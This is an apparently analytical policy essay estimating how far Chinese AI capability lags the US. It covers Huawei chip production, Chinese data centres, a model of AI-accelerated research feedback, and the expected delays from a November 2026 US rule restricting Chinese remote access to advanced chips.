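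The second row seems the most reasonable for the next year or two. The fourth combines American training runs with China's total stock, so it would apply only if American laboratories kept increasing their share of American chips and Chinese laboratories didn't increase their share of China's. Some measurements show the lag widening and others show it narrowing, and a change of 1.6 months a year is too small for them to detect reliably.

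### What Huawei can add

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output by the same measure, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. That is still more than the 630,000 H100e IFP had expected from all Chinese chipmakers together.

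Much of this output depends on memory that Huawei can't easily replace. About 430,000 of the chips are older Ascend 910Cs that use foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly from a stockpile that should run out in 2026. Another 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, and a quarter of those rely on smuggled memory. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 would take half of the year's supply of 950DTs.

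If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Its production would barely grow in two years, while Nvidia's would roughly quadruple. This estimate leaves out smuggled memory and any additional chips with slower memory, so it is closer to a low case than a forecast. It also understates what Huawei adds for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

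Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) converts its capacity to 81,000 H100e, about 7% of Colossus 2. The estimate comes from satellite images of cooling equipment, combined with assumptions about which chips Huawei had available. The site quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

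Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese data centre than Horinger, possibly used by ByteDance, that has 123,000 H100e and should reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. It would more than triple in a year without gaining on the largest American site. It is now 11% as large as Colossus 2, and in November 2027 it would be 11% as large as the 3.5 million H100e site planned at Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

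### The case for faster Chinese growth

Huawei's weakness in memory may be temporary. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's leading memory manufacturer, will go from starting 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's chips would perform nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times, so the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would hold it back almost as much as the memory shortage.

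That weakness is hard to fix, because Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the best Western chips' lead over the best Chinese chips in 16-bit speed had narrowed from tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Nvidia's B300 is now almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. The two comparisons use different number formats, which exaggerates the reversal, but the earlier trend towards parity has clearly not continued.

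Huawei has nevertheless brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to ServerNews. On paper, the chip matches the H200's 8-bit speed and has twice its memory bandwidth. Supply is less certain. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company can't even meet demand in China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

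The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic in *Escape Velocity*. It expects China's AI processors to be free of foreign constraints in 2027–2028 and its advanced memory in 2028. It notes that Huawei's AI chip revenue grew almost 14-fold between the third quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or about 3.2-fold a year. But much of the production used foreign wafers and memory, so the growth is weak evidence of what China can make without them.

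Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers expand far beyond current plans, Huawei produces 12–18 million H100e that year. This would be 12–18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but at least 12 times what Huawei could make from Chinese memory in 2028, which implies growth of about fourfold a year. If China's whole stock grew that fast while America's grew 2.5-fold a year, a 7-to-1 gap would close in a little over four years. With threefold Chinese growth, it would take almost 11 years.

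The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls remains mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay China's chip independence until the late 2030s. American compute growth might slow in the meantime. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028, whereas China added over eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. The extra power would let China install chips faster once it had them, but it can't replace missing chips.

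### If AI speeds up AI research

The two-stock model assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. If AI systems did much of the research, that rate would depend on how many there were and how capable they were. A country with more compute could run more of them, find better methods and get more out of its compute, so an early lead might compound.

For that to happen, AI systems would have to speed up research as a whole, not only coding. The extra research would have to produce results without waiting for scarce chips to test each idea. It would also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. And the country that found better methods would have to keep them from its rival for a while, since methods that spread at once help both sides.

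How much an early lead compounds depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that 1% more effective compute E eventually makes a country's methods f% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency A is then proportional to E^f. Since E = C × A,

E ∝ C^(1 / (1 − f))

Without feedback, f is 0, and doubling physical compute C doubles effective compute. If f is 0.5, doubling physical compute eventually quadruples effective compute. If f is 1 or more, each improvement leads to another at least as large, and an early lead can grow without limit.

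*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. If AI systems supplied all of that effort in proportion to effective compute, f would be about 1, right at the threshold. With the AI Futures Project's experiment bottleneck, a thousandfold increase in talent gives only a 25-fold speedup. This lowers f to 0.47, because 25 is 1,000 to the power of 0.47. Doubling a country's compute would then eventually multiply its effective compute by about 3.7.

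For a country that develops its own methods, feedback below the threshold doesn't change how many months a lasting increase in compute is worth. The factor 1 / (1 − f) raises both the gain and the yearly growth of effective compute, so it cancels. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lasting 1.45-fold increase is worth 2.7 months, whatever f is. But with feedback, each month represents more capability. A seven-month lag corresponds to about 8 ECI points when progress is 14 points a year, and would correspond to about 16 if progress were twice as fast.

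The benefit of a single shipment would normally fade before the feedback had its full effect. If the feedback is above the threshold, however, even a temporary advantage could become permanent. Someone who expects feedback that strong has good reason to value a shipment at far more than the months it initially gains.

There is little sign of feedback that strong so far. Such feedback should make progress accelerate, but the best ECI score has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI assistance. This is evidence of some feedback, but a single increase in speed is compatible with an f well below 1. Research on whether laboratories can replace experiments with more researchers, human or AI, is inconclusive.

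Steady progress so far is weaker evidence about later years. While people do an essential part of the work, they limit how much AI assistance can achieve, but this limit could disappear quickly once AI systems can do nearly all of the work. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period in 2027–2028, before China can make enough chips of its own. It thinks China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s.

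The expected date of strong feedback also affects which chip sales matter most. In the base case, 890,000 H200s bought at the end of 2025 would be worth about eight days of progress by the end of 2028 if China's stock grew 1.9-fold a year from 2 million H100e. A government that expects strong feedback around then should worry more about large sales shortly beforehand, or sales that grow every year, than about one shipment several years earlier.

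## Testing the estimates against the supply cut of November 2026

The formula for the value of extra chips also gives the progress lost when chips are taken away. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which offers a way to test the formula. For China as a whole, the base case predicts a loss of one to three months of progress. Moonshot, one of the most exposed developers, may release its next flagship model half a year late.

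### The rule on remote access

Until November, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

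According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The new rule changes that, and its stated purpose in BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

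A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight chips of that speed, the engineers' cluster was more than three times the threshold.

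The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres and includes access through intermediaries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought them for another purpose. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

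Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

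The rule may stop much less compute than its wording suggests. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that it doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, and that it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users. That exemption could matter a lot because the company that runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS's earlier support for a bill to give it authority over remote access might also help an operator who challenged the rule in court, since BIS apparently thought it needed the bill.

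### The predicted loss

According to Hindustan Times, IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and that smuggled chips provide another fifth. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of the total is roughly consistent with this, because its total leaves out rented chips. If its total included the million or so H100e that ChinaTalk estimated China was renting, the smuggled share would fall to about 22%.

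In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute was rented. Using a new model, it now estimates about a fifth. But it puts the rented share of compute suitable for training leading models at a third, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100e.

If a country loses a share x of its compute, the delay is

months lost = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln G

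Losing a quarter of its compute sets a country back further than gaining a quarter would move it ahead, because it then needs a third more compute to get back to where it was. The last column of the table assumes that China's compute would otherwise have grown 1.9-fold a year, as IFP forecasts, while its methods improved threefold.

| Compute lost | Base case, G = 15 | Fast catch-up, G = 100 | Slow compute growth, G = 5.7 |
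|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (rented share, ChinaTalk) | 1.0 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months |
| 25% (rented share, IFP) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 33% (rented share of compute for leading models) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 45% (rented and smuggled, IFP) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The last row is an upper bound for now. The new licences make smuggling harder, and the chip-tracking technology that Nvidia announced on 30 November may too, but neither removes chips already in China.

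ChinaTalk gets larger numbers because it measures the delay in compute, or how much later China's chip stock reaches a given size. It estimates that each ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will delay China's compute for leading models by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its title would therefore require the rule to stop a little over half of the rented compute. If China's stock grows 1.9-fold a year, a six-month delay leaves it with 27% less compute than it would have had. China's methods keep improving during the delay, so the delay in capability is only 1.4 months in the base case and 2.2 months with slow compute growth.

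### What the companies expect

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at a six-month pace K4 would be due in January 2027. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, The Business Times reports. Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The capacity available in China couldn't replace that compute. Moonshot has also reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

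Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because of American defences against distillation, and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. One person said that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. By that estimate, the rule could add anywhere from a few weeks to more than three months to the delay.

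The two larger companies, Tencent and Alibaba, have spoken publicly but less precisely. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, according to Hindustan Times. Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before BIS issued the rule. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's compute shortage could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

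### Why Moonshot's delay is longer than the national estimate

A national average is a poor guide to a company that rents most of its chips. In the base case, a developer delayed by six months has lost 74% of its compute, a reduction by a factor of 15^0.5, or 3.9. A loss that large is plausible for Moonshot, which prioritises overseas providers. Paul Triolo, a consultant cited by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips that the smaller laboratories lack.

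The leading laboratories may all depend on foreign data centres or smugglers more than the national average suggests. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. DePue made this claim in a post on X, so it deserves some caution.

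A longer release interval is also different from a longer capability lag. Suppose a developer's new models are always seven months behind the frontier at release. If it releases a model every six months, its best model is between seven and 13 months behind, or ten on average. If it releases one every 12 months, its best model is between seven and 19 months behind, or 13 on average. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, about as much as halving a developer's compute adds in the base case. This assumes that each model improves on the last by twice as much as before. If each improved only as much as before, the lag would grow by six months every year.

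Smaller releases can partly make up for a delayed larger model. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, the delay sets users back much less than the release dates suggest.

The companies have also lost growth they were counting on. ServerNews reports IFP's earlier forecast that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027. If China lost all its rented compute and everything else went as forecast, it would have 3.6 million H100e instead of 4.6 million at first, and 6 million instead of 8.8 million a year later. Over that year, the base-case loss would rise from 1.1 months of AI progress to 1.7. China would need almost six months of growth to return to 4.6 million.

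The lost growth can matter much more for a single laboratory. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, 40,000 of them rented abroad, and had planned to rent another 50,000. Losing the existing rentals cuts its compute fivefold, which sets it back 7.1 months. Relative to the 100,000 chips it expected to have, the cut is tenfold and the setback is 10.2 months.

The national lag depends on the best Chinese model, whoever makes it, so it would not necessarily grow by six months. If Moonshot fell behind but DeepSeek or Alibaba kept up, the measured national lag would change little. Ahmed projects a lag of up to nine months, which implies that chip controls and distillation defences together would add two to three months. That is close to the national estimates in the table.

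### How much the reports count as evidence

Moonshot's expected delay is consistent with quite different estimates of how much time extra compute saves. If only compute growth counts, so that G is 5, losing 55% of its chips sets a developer back six months. The loss would have to be 74% in the base case and 90% at the fast catch-up rate. Moonshot rents nearly all its chips, so any of these losses seems possible, and we can't use its expected delay to determine which version of the formula is right.

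The reports are also forecasts, mostly from unnamed people. The forecast that Moonshot's interval will double assumes that it loses all overseas access, but existing providers can continue until February and may then get licences. The rule can't have made GLM-5.5 miss a November release by shutting down existing clusters, because they are still allowed to operate, but it may have disrupted plans for new ones.

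American developers were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defences take effect sooner than limits on remote access, because they make post-training harder, while the limits mainly affect the large pretraining runs for flagship models. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that some of the slowdown would have happened without any loss of chips.

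Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. They can blame Washington when they explain a late model to investors, and complaints about a shortage might persuade Beijing to admit more H200s. But smaller laboratories also have a reason to play down their problems. They aren't profitable and need new models to raise money, and an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times calls stalling "an existential risk" for them. Lau's and Wu's public statements are more reliable than anonymous ones, but neither gave a number of months.

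The reports are decent evidence that Chinese developers considered rented chips valuable and hard to replace, but weak evidence about how many months of progress those chips were worth. They neither confirm nor contradict the base case.

### What 2027 could show

How much compute China actually loses is the most important thing to learn. ChinaTalk attributes about half of the uncertainty in its estimate to the rule's reach, which depends on licences, exemptions and evasion. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, and middlemen might lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also release the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. If China lost a million rented H100e but gained those H200s, its compute would fall by only 9%, and the base-case loss would shrink to 12 days. In that case, a stable lag in 2027 would not be evidence that compute matters little.

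If many operators stop serving Chinese customers in February, comparing laboratories will be more useful than measuring the national lag. The measured lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, so a change of one or two months would be too small to detect. But in the base case, a laboratory that lost 75% of its compute should fall behind by 6.1 months, and one that lost 25% by 1.3 months. That difference of almost five months should be visible across several models, provided somebody can find out how much compute each laboratory lost.

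Such a comparison would also help separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of better defences against distillation. If better defences are the main cause of the slowdown, laboratories that train largely in China should slow down too, and the delays should appear early and in smaller updates. If the main cause is lost compute, the delays should appear after February, mostly in flagship models from companies that rented compute abroad. The test would be imperfect, because laboratories can switch to distilling from other American models, as Moonshot has.

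Kimi K4's capability will be more informative than its release date. If K4 comes out in mid-2027 and is no further behind the frontier than K3 was at its release, Moonshot will have lost time between releases but kept pace with the frontier. If K4 is several months further behind, the shortage will have reduced what the company could build. Another long gap between releases followed by another small gain in capability would suggest that progress depends on compute more strongly than the base case assumes.

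Models trained entirely on Chinese chips would show whether domestic supply can replace what the rule removes. Chan calls their performance the "real benchmark" (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Triolo considers 2027 critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. The domestic chipmakers' market share is a poorer guide, because it would rise if foreign chips stopped arriving, even without any increase in Chinese output. The bank UBS expects that share to rise from 40% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2028.
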